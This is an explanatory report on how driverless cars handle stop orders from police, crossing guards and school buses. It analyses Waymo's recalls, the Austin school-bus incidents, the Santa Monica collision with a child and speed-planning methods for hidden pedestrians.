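### When a stop sign is an order

Drivers are legally required to stop when a crossing guard holds up a stop sign, but not when they see one printed on a shirt. Software that recognises only the sign's shape will either stop for both or drive past both.

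When a camera detects a stop sign 50 metres ahead, the software first has to work out what is carrying it, which could be a post, a hand, a shirt, a billboard or the folding arm of a school bus. If a person is holding or wearing the sign, the software then has to judge whether that person has the authority to stop traffic, as a crossing guard or road worker does. A man in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign may still have a good reason to wave a car down without that authority, such as a crash round the bend.

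The software also has to determine who the order is for, because a guard may be stopping the cross street while waving the car through. It has to consider place and time as well, since a guard walking home with the sign under one arm is no longer directing traffic.

A detailed map can help the software identify false stop signs because it lists the permanent ones. The stop sign on Weedman's billboard would be missing from the map, which would be evidence that it isn't real. After one false stop, the company could mark the billboard so that its whole fleet ignored it. But the map also doesn't list a crossing guard's sign or one that road workers put up that morning. A car that ignored every unmapped stop sign would be right to ignore one on a T-shirt, but it would also ignore these real signs.

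Tracking an object over time shows how it moves. A sign on a post stays still, a picture on a bus moves with the bus, and a sign that someone raises and turns towards the traffic is probably an instruction. Tracking helps less when a man with a stop sign printed on his shirt stands still, and it fails when something blocks the view or the software discards the object's history, as Uber's did in Tempe.

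Depth sensing, which can use laser scanners or pairs of cameras, measures how far away each surface is. It works well for telling pictures of people from real pedestrians, because an actor in a bus advertisement lies flat against the side of the bus rather than standing in front of it. Flatness doesn't expose a false stop sign, since real ones are flat too, but depth sensing can reveal that an octagon on a billboard is far larger than any road sign.

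Depth readings also become sparser with distance. At 50 metres, a scanner that takes a reading every 0.1 degrees has readings about 9 cm apart, so only three or four fall across a print 30 cm wide. That is too few to tell a printed shirt from a small sign held against the chest.

The software has to use clothing, gestures and surroundings to infer whether a person has the authority to direct traffic, because no map or sensor measures authority directly. An impostor in a high-visibility vest would fool many human drivers as well.

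### The costs of stopping and of driving on

A car that is unsure whether an order is genuine can weigh probability against harm, as a planner can for the woman at the kerb. Let p be the probability that the order is genuine, N the cost of a needless stop and M the cost of missing a genuine order. Stopping is the better choice when

p·M > (1 − p)·N, or equivalently p > N/(M + N)

The numbers here are invented for illustration. If a needless stop carries a penalty of 1 and a missed order to stop carries a penalty of 50, the car should stop whenever p, the probability that the order is genuine, is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose the software gives the stop sign on a man's shirt a 5% chance of being a genuine order. The table adds a third choice, in which the car slows down early and watches for more evidence.

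| Action | Cost if the order is genuine | Cost if it is not | Expected cost at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Slow down and watch | 5 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

On these numbers, stopping for Carr's shirt is sensible for a car that is 95% sure the sign is false. Slowing down is better still if the car detects the sign early enough to learn more before it has to decide.

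A needless stop is more dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* describes such a crash on 25 May 2026, about an hour after the bus's first passenger trip. An oncoming tour bus passed close to the centre line, and the automated bus braked from 27 km/h (17 mph) to a stop in 2.84 seconds. A tram about 12 metres behind hit it at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt. The operator's report suggests that the tram was probably following too closely, but the braking may also have disrupted traffic.

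The bus slowed at an average of only about 2.6 m/s², so even a moderate stop can surprise a driver following closely. If stopping in front of a tram adds an expected penalty of 9, whether or not the order is genuine, the car in the example should stop only when p is above about 20%. At 5%, it should keep going or slow gently.

The right choice also depends on how many people copy Carr. Now, someone displaying an octagon beside a road is usually a guard or a worker. If printed shirts became common, p would fall for every octagon that the software could not confidently identify. A car that stopped less often for shirts would then be more likely to drive past a guard.

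### Police officers directing traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi crashed at an intersection after failing to stay stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the account that Waymo later gave to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The car stopped when the officer signalled, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

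The software had therefore understood the signal correctly. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's report on the filing, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo found that its system did not reliably keep following an order while the person who gave it was out of view. Waymo linked no other crash to the fault.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November. Waymo filed the recall with NHTSA on 19 November. It covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The second recall concerned robotaxis that entered closed freeway lanes.

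After an officer orders the car to stop, the software has to distinguish between an officer who is hidden and one who has left. It can check whether an object blocks the car's view of the place where it last detected him. While the view is blocked, the car should stay stopped. Once the view clears and the place is empty, the car can move off slowly. Holding the order until the officer cancels it would be simpler, but he may leave while a lorry blocks the view, and the waiting car would then block the intersection.

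Like the ball and the parked cars, an officer's signal is also a cue. Someone standing in the middle of an intersection can often see traffic that the car cannot, so an order to wait is evidence that there may be a hidden vehicle. In the May crash, the obstruction hid the other vehicle from the car's sensors, so the intersection looked clear, but the stop order was a sign that it might not be.

Police can also give orders without hand signals. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back freeway traffic while it cleared debris, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a Waymo edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars until officers drove into the gap to block it. The robotaxi then went back into line.

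In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes his first traffic break, soon after he moved to California. He had never heard of the practice, but he slowed and stayed behind the police car because it was weaving across the lanes with its lights on, and drivers were clearly not meant to pass. He also asks what a robotaxi should do when someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. The expected-cost rule favours caution, since obeying a false order to go could do far more harm than obeying a false order to stop.

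### Can vision-language models read gestures?

Vision-language models, the image-and-text models on which VLAs are built, might recognise such signals without special training. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested this in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* They distinguish what a person intends to do, which matters for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross, from what that person intends others to do, which matters for obeying an officer.

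The researchers filmed one actor making gestures such as "Stop", "Reverse", "Follow" and "Hail" in front of a white wall, one to two metres from the camera. They cut the eight videos into eight-frame clips of about a quarter of a second and used three models to assign each clip to one of nine classes. For comparison, they classified the gestures from captions that licensed drivers had written.

The drivers' captions had an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.39 for VideoLLaMA3, 0.17 for Qwen2 and 0.14 for VideoLLaMA2. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses gestures or applies a label wrongly.

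Qwen2 labelled 56 of the 62 pieces "Stop" and the other six "Hail". A car that relied on it would seldom miss an order to stop, but it would also stay put when an officer waved it on. VideoLLaMA2 labelled 53 pieces "Hail". VideoLLaMA3 did fairly well on "Stop" and "Hail", with F1 above 0.70 for each, but confused "Reverse" with "Stop". One of the drivers also described a piece of the "Reverse" video as almost a signal to stop or slow down.

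A quarter of a second is little time to read a gesture, which helps explain why even the drivers' captions scored only 0.70. The drivers also had the advantage of knowing the whole video and its title. The test used one actor and no traffic, so it can't establish how often models would fail on a street, although a plain wall and a camera within two metres should make the task easier. Bossen and colleagues chose models small enough to run offline, and larger or newer ones may do better. In an informal trial, they also showed ChatGPT-4o a picture of a girl walking with her arms at her sides, and its answer described her as raising one arm.

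*Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (Greer, Fleig and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping research group, still finds vision alone inadequate for reading guidance from people outside the car. It proposes adding microphones, since traffic directors also use whistles and speech. Microphones can pick up a whistle when traffic hides the officer, as happened in May, but the software would have to separate it from street noise and work out whom it was for. Text placed in a scene can also mislead models that read it.

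### Simulated officers in SemanticPlan

Recognising an order is useful only if the planner then obeys it. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, test whether planners do so. Their closed-loop benchmark, SemanticPlan, has over 230 scenarios of more than 50 types. They added people and vehicles controlled by a vision-language model to real driving scenes from the nuPlan dataset. Each simulated person has a written role, such as a traffic officer who must stop the car, and the model chooses that person's next action every two seconds.

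The scenarios fall into two tracks. The collision-prone track includes a child who runs after a ball and a pedestrian who dashes across the road to catch a bus. A planner's score on this track is the car's progress along the route multiplied by how well it stays on the road, and drops to zero if the car causes a collision. The best of eight planners, PDM Hybrid, scored 0.651 out of 1. Diffusion Planner, a learned system, made the most progress (0.935) but scored only 0.373 overall because it drove unsafely.

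The semantic track covers orders and social rules. In two of its scenario types, traffic police tell the car to stop or to change lanes. The score for these and similar scenes is the average of

p̃·(1 − r)

Here p̃ is the car's progress up to its first safety violation, and r is a penalty between 0 and 1. In the police scenes, r is zero only if the car follows the order. In most other scenes, r grows with how long the car is inside a zone it should avoid and how much area it overlaps. Where stopping is the right response, Gu and colleagues adjust the goal so that waiting in a safe place counts as success.

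The track also has scenes that test how the car uses its horn. Some require it to honk to make progress, for instance when a cat is asleep on the road, and others penalise it for honking at people such as police officers or an injured rider.

All three planners in this track use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple set of equations that adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead. The first uses IDM alone, the second adds a language model that can change lanes and honk, and the third also lets the language model order a stop.

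| Planner | Progress, orders and zones | Penalty, orders and zones | Overall score, including horn scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.580 | 0.574 | 0.353 |
| IDM with language model | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.389 |
| IDM with language model that can stop | 0.395 | 0.146 | 0.309 |

Adding the language model hardly reduced the penalty, and most of the improvement came from the horn scenes. When the model could also trigger a stop, the penalty fell by about three-quarters, but progress fell by a third and the overall score dropped below that of IDM alone. Gu and colleagues call this version overly conservative. That judgement depends on how much weight the score gives to progress, and a developer who thought a missed order was 50 times as bad as a needless stop might well prefer this version.

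The two types of police scene are a small part of the track, and Gu and colleagues do not report a separate score for them, so a planner could ignore every officer and still do reasonably well. The planner also receives each person's visible action as a written phrase, such as "waving to stop a car", so it never has to recognise the gesture. The researchers left out situations that depend mainly on appearance, which would exclude a stop sign on a shirt.

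SemanticPlan therefore tests whether a system obeys orders that have already been recognised for it, whereas Bossen and colleagues tested recognition without any driving. On the road, a system must do both, so the errors accumulate. A system that recognised 90% of officers' orders and obeyed 90% of those it recognised would fail to follow almost one order in five.

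## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, notes that all 50 states apply this rule to both directions of traffic on a two-lane road without a median. State laws differ on wider and divided roads.

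The rule exists because a bus hides anyone who walks in front of it. A child who has just got off may cross to the far side of the road, and a passing driver will not see her until she steps out beyond the bumper. Drivers passing a line of parked vans have to judge how likely it is that the vans hide a child. The school bus rule removes the need for that judgement by requiring drivers to wait, even if every child in sight is safely on the pavement.

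This should help an automated car too, since it only has to recognise the signals and wait until they end. But Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, often after first slowing or stopping for them.

### From the Atlanta video to the December recall

In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo driving around a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the robotaxi came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away down the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

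The school district in Austin, Texas, then checked the video from its own buses. No bus driver had reported a Waymo, according to a district police official quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, a robotaxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

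The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, an NHTSA director asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district was still making the same request in January.

Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the fault to a bad interaction between two parts of its software. One was an existing feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The other was a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, which was part of a release dated 20 August and reached much of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking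 the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

Making room for a bus is sensible when it is trying to pull out, but the repaired software no longer puts this above the duty to wait. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed the repair on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before the recall began. Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) adds that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

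The fault may not explain every violation. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any that took place before 20 August must have had another cause. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations are also not among Waymo's 12 citations, although some of these may not have led to a citation that Waymo could match to the fault.

### Violations after the repair

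The Austin district complained that five of the 19 violations by Waymo cars came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had reassured the district. Those five are weak evidence that the software repair failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the new software.

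Later cases are harder to excuse. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. On 19 December, another drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Two more violations occurred on 12 and 14 January 2026. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total in mid-January as 24, while Blad gives 23. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports another case on 25 March.

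### The Austin event of 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo with nobody inside was heading east on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no median. A westbound school bus had stopped in its right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The road was dry and the light was good. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this order of events:

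1. The Waymo stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three vehicles going the same way as the bus passed it in the next lane.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, using the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

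Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and none hit anyone. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence looks different from the fault that Waymo had repaired. The car requested help, waited and then acted on a wrong answer, rather than moving off at once to clear the road. The November repair could therefore have worked as Waymo intended and still have made no difference that morning.

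It is unclear why the car sent the question after it had correctly stopped. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says that other vehicles passing the bus prompted it, but the NTSB's report gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, the software treated other drivers' behaviour as evidence about the bus. That often works, as when a steady flow of cars through an intersection usually means a green light, but here several drivers were breaking the law.

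### Remote assistance as a fallback

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless car, without steering it. Remote agents can also help after a crash. When a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica later that January, an agent in Novi called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says that company executives present remote assistance as optional advice, like phoning a friend. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since the car does the driving and can usually wait for an answer, and a person can often make sense of a scene the software has never encountered. Even when the advice is wrong, the car can still brake for people it detects. In NHTSA's recall report on the 2025 fault, Waymo makes a similar point, saying that the cars' sensors were fully working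 as they passed the buses.

That last protection is weakest when a child is hidden in front of the bus, which is also when the school-bus law matters most. A car driving past the bus cannot detect the child until she steps out, and even at 20 mph it may then be too close to stop.

Koopman regards current robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver. He thinks they could not operate without remote assistants except within very narrow limits, so he rejects the idea that the assistants' advice is optional. He does not object to using assistants if four conditions hold. The car must detect when it needs help. The assistant must understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened before the call. There must be enough time and control to resolve the problem. The company must also keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, because the car often cannot detect them.

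On 12 January, the car was standing still when it sent its question to the agent, so time was probably not the main difficulty. The agent answered incorrectly, and the NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain whether the agent had a poor view, misunderstood the question or made a slip. Each cause would need a different remedy, since better training does little for an agent whose picture doesn't show the stop arm.

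Koopman's own example of an uncatchable mistake is a car that cannot tell whether a traffic light is red and gets the wrong answer. The Austin car may have been better placed, because it had been confident enough to stop for the bus. How much weight it should have given the agent's "No" depends on how sure it was. Let π be the car's own estimate of the probability that the signals are active, and e the agent's error rate, taken as equal for both answers. If the agent's mistakes do not depend on the car's, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

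π·e / (π·e + (1 − π)·(1 − e))

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time. If the car was 95% sure that the signals were active, there is still about a 28% chance that they are active after the agent answers "No". With the invented penalties in the earlier example of stop orders, stopping was the better choice when that chance was above about 2%, so this car should keep waiting. If the car was only 50% sure, the "No" lowers the chance to 2%, and going becomes defensible.

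A car that is nearly sure could send the question to a second agent. If that agent independently also answered "No", the 28% would fall to about 0.8%. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake, and waiting for the bus to leave usually causes only a short delay anyway.

Koopman also worries that an event such as a power cut can leave many robotaxis needing help at once, and that a company staffed for an ordinary day may then have too few people to respond.

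### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and closed its earlier evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified in the earlier evaluation took place after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the software fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

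Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and wants further talks about how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

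NHTSA uses a query to gather evidence, so opening one does not mean it has found that the repair failed. It may then press for a new or wider recall, or close the matter. The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced its recalls over police signals and closed freeway lanes. The NTSB's separate investigation, which began in January 2026, could take longer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began.

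NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents came after the repair does not show whether the monthly rate rose or fell, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair. If there had been ten incidents in those two months and 15 in the next ten, 60% would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 1.5. The manufacturer's actual count and the total are marked confidential in the filing.

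Waymo's reply also has gaps, because an incident leads to a citation only if the bus has a camera, someone reviews the video and the police act on it. The earliest event that Waymo traced to the 2025 fault did not lead to a citation. The months since March also include the summer break, when few school buses run. Still, the spring and autumn terms contain many school weeks, and if Austin kept checking its video as before, the lack of citations in those weeks would be good evidence of improvement. The two statements can both be true if most of the later incidents happened in the first months after the repair.

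### Judging whether the repair worked

Austin's figures allow a rough comparison. The district counted 19 violations in the 12.4 weeks to 14 November, or 1.5 a week. Using its total of 24, there were five more by mid-January. Allowing three weeks for the Thanksgiving and winter holidays leaves about five school weeks, so the later rate was about one a week. The ratio R of the later rate to the earlier one is about 0.65, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for it is

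R × exp(±1.96·√(1/19 + 1/5))

which runs from about 0.24 to 1.75. The rate may have dropped by three-quarters or risen by three-quarters. These counts can show that violations continued, but not whether the repair made them less common.

The comparison also assumes that Waymo's cars met as many stopped buses per school week after the repair as before. If encounters had doubled because Waymo put more cars near schools, an unchanged weekly number of violations would mean that each encounter had become half as likely to end in one. The number of encounters is missing, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to report it for each vehicle. NHTSA also asked about the role of remote assistance and requested video of any case in which a remote agent took part. Waymo could claim confidentiality for its answers.

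Waymo has given only one public figure for encounters, and it is vague. In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States, which means that stopped buses are not rare for the fleet as a whole. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would put the failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take one week, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take ten. Waymo can therefore measure fairly quickly how well its repair works, while outsiders have to rely on cameras in a few cities.

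| Evidence needed | What it would help settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Violations by date and software release | Whether they became rarer after the repair | Austin's counts to mid-January and scattered later cases |
| Encounters with stopped buses | The failure rate per encounter | "Thousands" a week, nationwide |
| The cause of each later violation | Whether the old fault returned or a different one appeared | The outline of the 12 January event |
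| Remote agents' answers and errors | Whether the fallback is reliable | One wrong answer |
| Human drivers' violations per encounter | Whether Waymo does better than they do | An estimate of 42 million violations a year |

A single average could hide the problem even if Waymo published it, because most encounters are probably easy, such as stopping behind a bus on a narrow street where nobody else can pass. The 2025 fault appeared only when the software classified its car as being in the way, and the January error followed a question to an agent. An evaluator would want separate rates for these harder encounters and for different road layouts.

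The 42 million figure, which Blad takes from an association of state school-transport directors, is based on surveys. It shows that human drivers often break the rule, as the drivers of five other vehicles did on East Oltorf Street. But it can't support Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers without a count of how often those drivers met a stopped bus. Video that also showed the vehicles that stopped would let an evaluator calculate how often Waymo's cars and human drivers broke the rule at the same places and times.

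Finding the cause of these failures matters as much as counting them, because different causes need different remedies. Koopman doubts that more training data will reliably correct unsafe behaviour, and cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He suggests that end-to-end learning may make such behaviour hard to remove, but calls this speculation. The fault behind the 2025 recall was easier to trace, because Waymo's engineers could identify the release and the feature involved.

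That fault also came from an update to how the software predicted other road users, not to its rules for school buses. A later update could disrupt the same behaviour again. Waymo can guard against this by testing each new release on recorded encounters before it reaches the road, including long waits and cases in which other drivers pass the bus, and by counting violations per encounter again after release.

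## A child steps out from behind a stopped car in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo robotaxi was passing a line of stopped cars outside a school at 17 mph when a nine-year-old girl ran out from behind one of them, and the robotaxi hit her. The law requires drivers to wait for a stopped school bus but not for a line of ordinary cars, so they have to judge for themselves how slowly to pass.

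### The collision on 24th Street

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video from a school security camera and the car. At about 8:30 a.m., in clear, dry weather, the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. With nobody inside, it turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. Five vehicles were queued in the oncoming lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street.

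The girl got out of the fifth vehicle by its right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi. She went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The robotaxi was approaching from the other end of the Suburban, so the large SUV stood between its sensors and the gap. The robotaxi braked, struck her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The collision happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of an adjacent 15-mph school zone.

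The first official account was different. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's inquiry on 28 January, describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several double-parked vehicles in the area. Waymo's own crash report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), mentions vehicles stopped in the oncoming lane, which fits the queue the NTSB described. The difference affects what a driver should expect, because a double-parked car near a school is probably letting someone out, whereas a car waiting at a stop sign usually moves on with everyone still inside. At drop-off time, though, children also get out of queuing cars, as the girl did.

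Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 17 mph before braking and under 6 mph when it hit the child, and claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no contact speed, so that figure rests on Waymo's data. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police did not report any injuries, but Waymo later told NHTSA that the girl had minor ones. She did not need an ambulance.

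### NHTSA's question about caution

Nobody in the car's position could have seen the girl before she reached the gap, but there were several cues that a child might appear:

- It was the normal drop-off hour, and the school was close by.
- There were other children and a crossing guard in the area.
- Vehicles had stopped where passengers could get out of them.
- The Suburban was tall enough to hide a nine-year-old.
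- The car had just left a 15-mph school zone and was still in a school zone.
- The car had itself just dropped off a passenger at the school.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It is also examining what the car did after the impact and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

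Waymo's published defence is mostly that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard. This is evidence that the car reacted quickly, but it leaves open whether the car should have been going more slowly when she appeared. A car with the same sensors and brakes that had slowed to 12 mph because of the school would have reacted equally fast and needed less than half the braking distance.

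The car may have been driving at 17 mph, below the 25-mph limit, only because it was still speeding up after turning at a stop sign and leaving a 15-mph zone. A record of its speed over the preceding seconds would help show whether it was accelerating toward 25 mph or keeping its speed down as a precaution. NHTSA asked for that record, along with video of the 30 seconds before contact and the paths the software was planning.

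The agency also asked how Waymo maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars detect groups of children, and how often each car has driven through a school zone. The last figure would help in calculating the rate of collisions per trip through a school zone. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers.

Police said the girl had entered the road outside an available crosswalk and away from the guard on duty, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That is relevant to who was at fault, but a driver near a school has to allow for children who cross this way.

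Neither inquiry appears to have ended. In September, the NTSB still listed the crash as under investigation. On 9 November, Chen (2026) mentioned NHTSA's Santa Monica inquiry in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* but did not report an outcome.

### How much slower would have been enough?

The two published speeds allow only a rough, illustrative estimate, because neither the car's deceleration nor the distance at which the girl appeared is public.

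If the robotaxi braked at 8 m/s², it needed about 3.6 metres to stop from 17 mph. It had braked for about 3.2 metres and slowed to 6 mph when it hit the child, so it was about 45 centimetres short of stopping. If it also took 0.3 seconds to respond, it travelled another 2.3 metres before the brakes took hold, which means she came into view about 5.4 metres ahead. With the same braking and response time, a car approaching at about 16 mph would have stopped within that distance.

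Changing the assumptions changes the distance a great deal but hardly affects the speed:

| Deceleration | Response time | Distance from exposure to contact | Approach speed that stops within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 0 s | 3.2 m | 15.9 mph |
| 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 5.4 m | 16.2 mph |
| 8 m/s² | 1 s | 10.8 m | 16.5 mph |
| 5 m/s² | 0.3 s | 7.3 m | 16.1 mph |
| 5 m/s² | 1 s | 12.7 m | 16.4 mph |

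This is because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 6 mph the robotaxi had only about 12% of its energy at 17 mph, and approaching 1 mph slower would have removed nearly all of the rest. The result depends more on the contact speed. If the car hit her at 8 mph rather than 6, it would have had to approach at about 15.5 mph to stop in time, assuming the same deceleration of 8 m/s² and response time of 0.3 seconds.

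On these assumptions, 15 mph would have been slow enough in either case. If the lower limit had extended another 12 metres and the car had kept to it, the car would probably have stopped just short of her.

The calculation leaves out the time brakes take to reach full force. It also treats the girl as a fixed obstacle, although she was running. She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. At an assumed running speed of 3 m/s, she would have covered another half metre in under 0.2 seconds. A slower car would have reached her path later, and she might have got past the car even if it had not quite stopped. It would also have been further back when she appeared, unless it had started down the street earlier.

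Even 16 mph can be too fast beside a queue of cars. If the girl had appeared four metres ahead instead of 5.4, a car with the same brakes and response time travelling at 17 mph would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one travelling at 15 mph would have hit her at about 8 mph. At 10 mph, the car would have stopped before reaching her. The planner has to choose a speed before anyone appears, so it cannot use the distance that investigators work out afterwards.

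### Imagined pedestrians

One way to choose is to have the planner add an imaginary road user, often called a phantom agent, at the edge of each hidden area. The planner then treats the phantom as someone who could step into the lane at any moment. If the phantom is x metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ax) − at

This is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed, with v the car's speed, a its deceleration and t its response time. With a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a response time of 0.3 seconds, the limit is about 23 mph when the phantom is ten metres away, 15 mph at five metres and 8 mph at two.

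The rule is simple and an engineer can check it, but it produces very awkward driving. The limit drops towards zero as the car approaches the gap between two stopped vehicles, then jumps once the car has passed, because the next phantom is further away. In a queue with a gap every seven metres, the limit would jump to about 19 mph after each gap. A planner that followed it closely would brake hard every second or two, and one that drove smoothly would have to crawl the whole way.

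The rule also sets the same speed beside the Suburban at 8:30 on a school morning as beside a parked van at midnight, unless someone adds the probability that a road user is hidden there.

### Places a hidden person could reach

The phantom rule is stricter than necessary because it ignores the time a real person needs to get from the edge of the queue into the car's path. A reachable set accounts for that time. Suppose nobody in the hidden area can move faster than w. After τ seconds, anyone who started there must be within w·τ of it. The reachable set is every point within that distance, so it grows as τ increases. The planner accepts a path only if the car stays out of the set at every moment, or can stop before entering it.

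For a car passing a queue, the rule can be reduced to a short formula. Let g be the sideways gap between the queue and the car's path. A person who appears at the edge of the queue reaches the path after g/w seconds. If the car is far enough away, it can stop first, and if it is close enough, its front will already have passed her. Between these cases there may be a range of distances at which the car can do neither. The range disappears if

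v ≤ 2a·(g/w − t)

With the same deceleration and response time as before, the limits are:

| Gap between queue and car's path | Person walking at 1.5 m/s | Person running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 13 mph | 1 mph |
| 1.5 m | 25 mph | 7 mph |
| 2 m | 37 mph | 13 mph |

The formula considers only the front of the car, so the person could still run into its side. Increasing the gap from one metre to two raises the car's speed limit for a running child from walking pace or less to 13 mph. At 17 mph, the robotaxi would have needed a gap of about 2.3 metres to satisfy the rule for a child running at 3 m/s, and a street with a lane of queuing traffic may not have that much room.

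A reachable set gives a guarantee only while its assumptions hold, including the top speed assumed for the hidden road user. A cautious engineer will therefore assume a high top speed, which makes the car creep past almost every obstruction. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* that such methods overestimate risk because they leave out how traffic usually moves.

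### Learned risk maps

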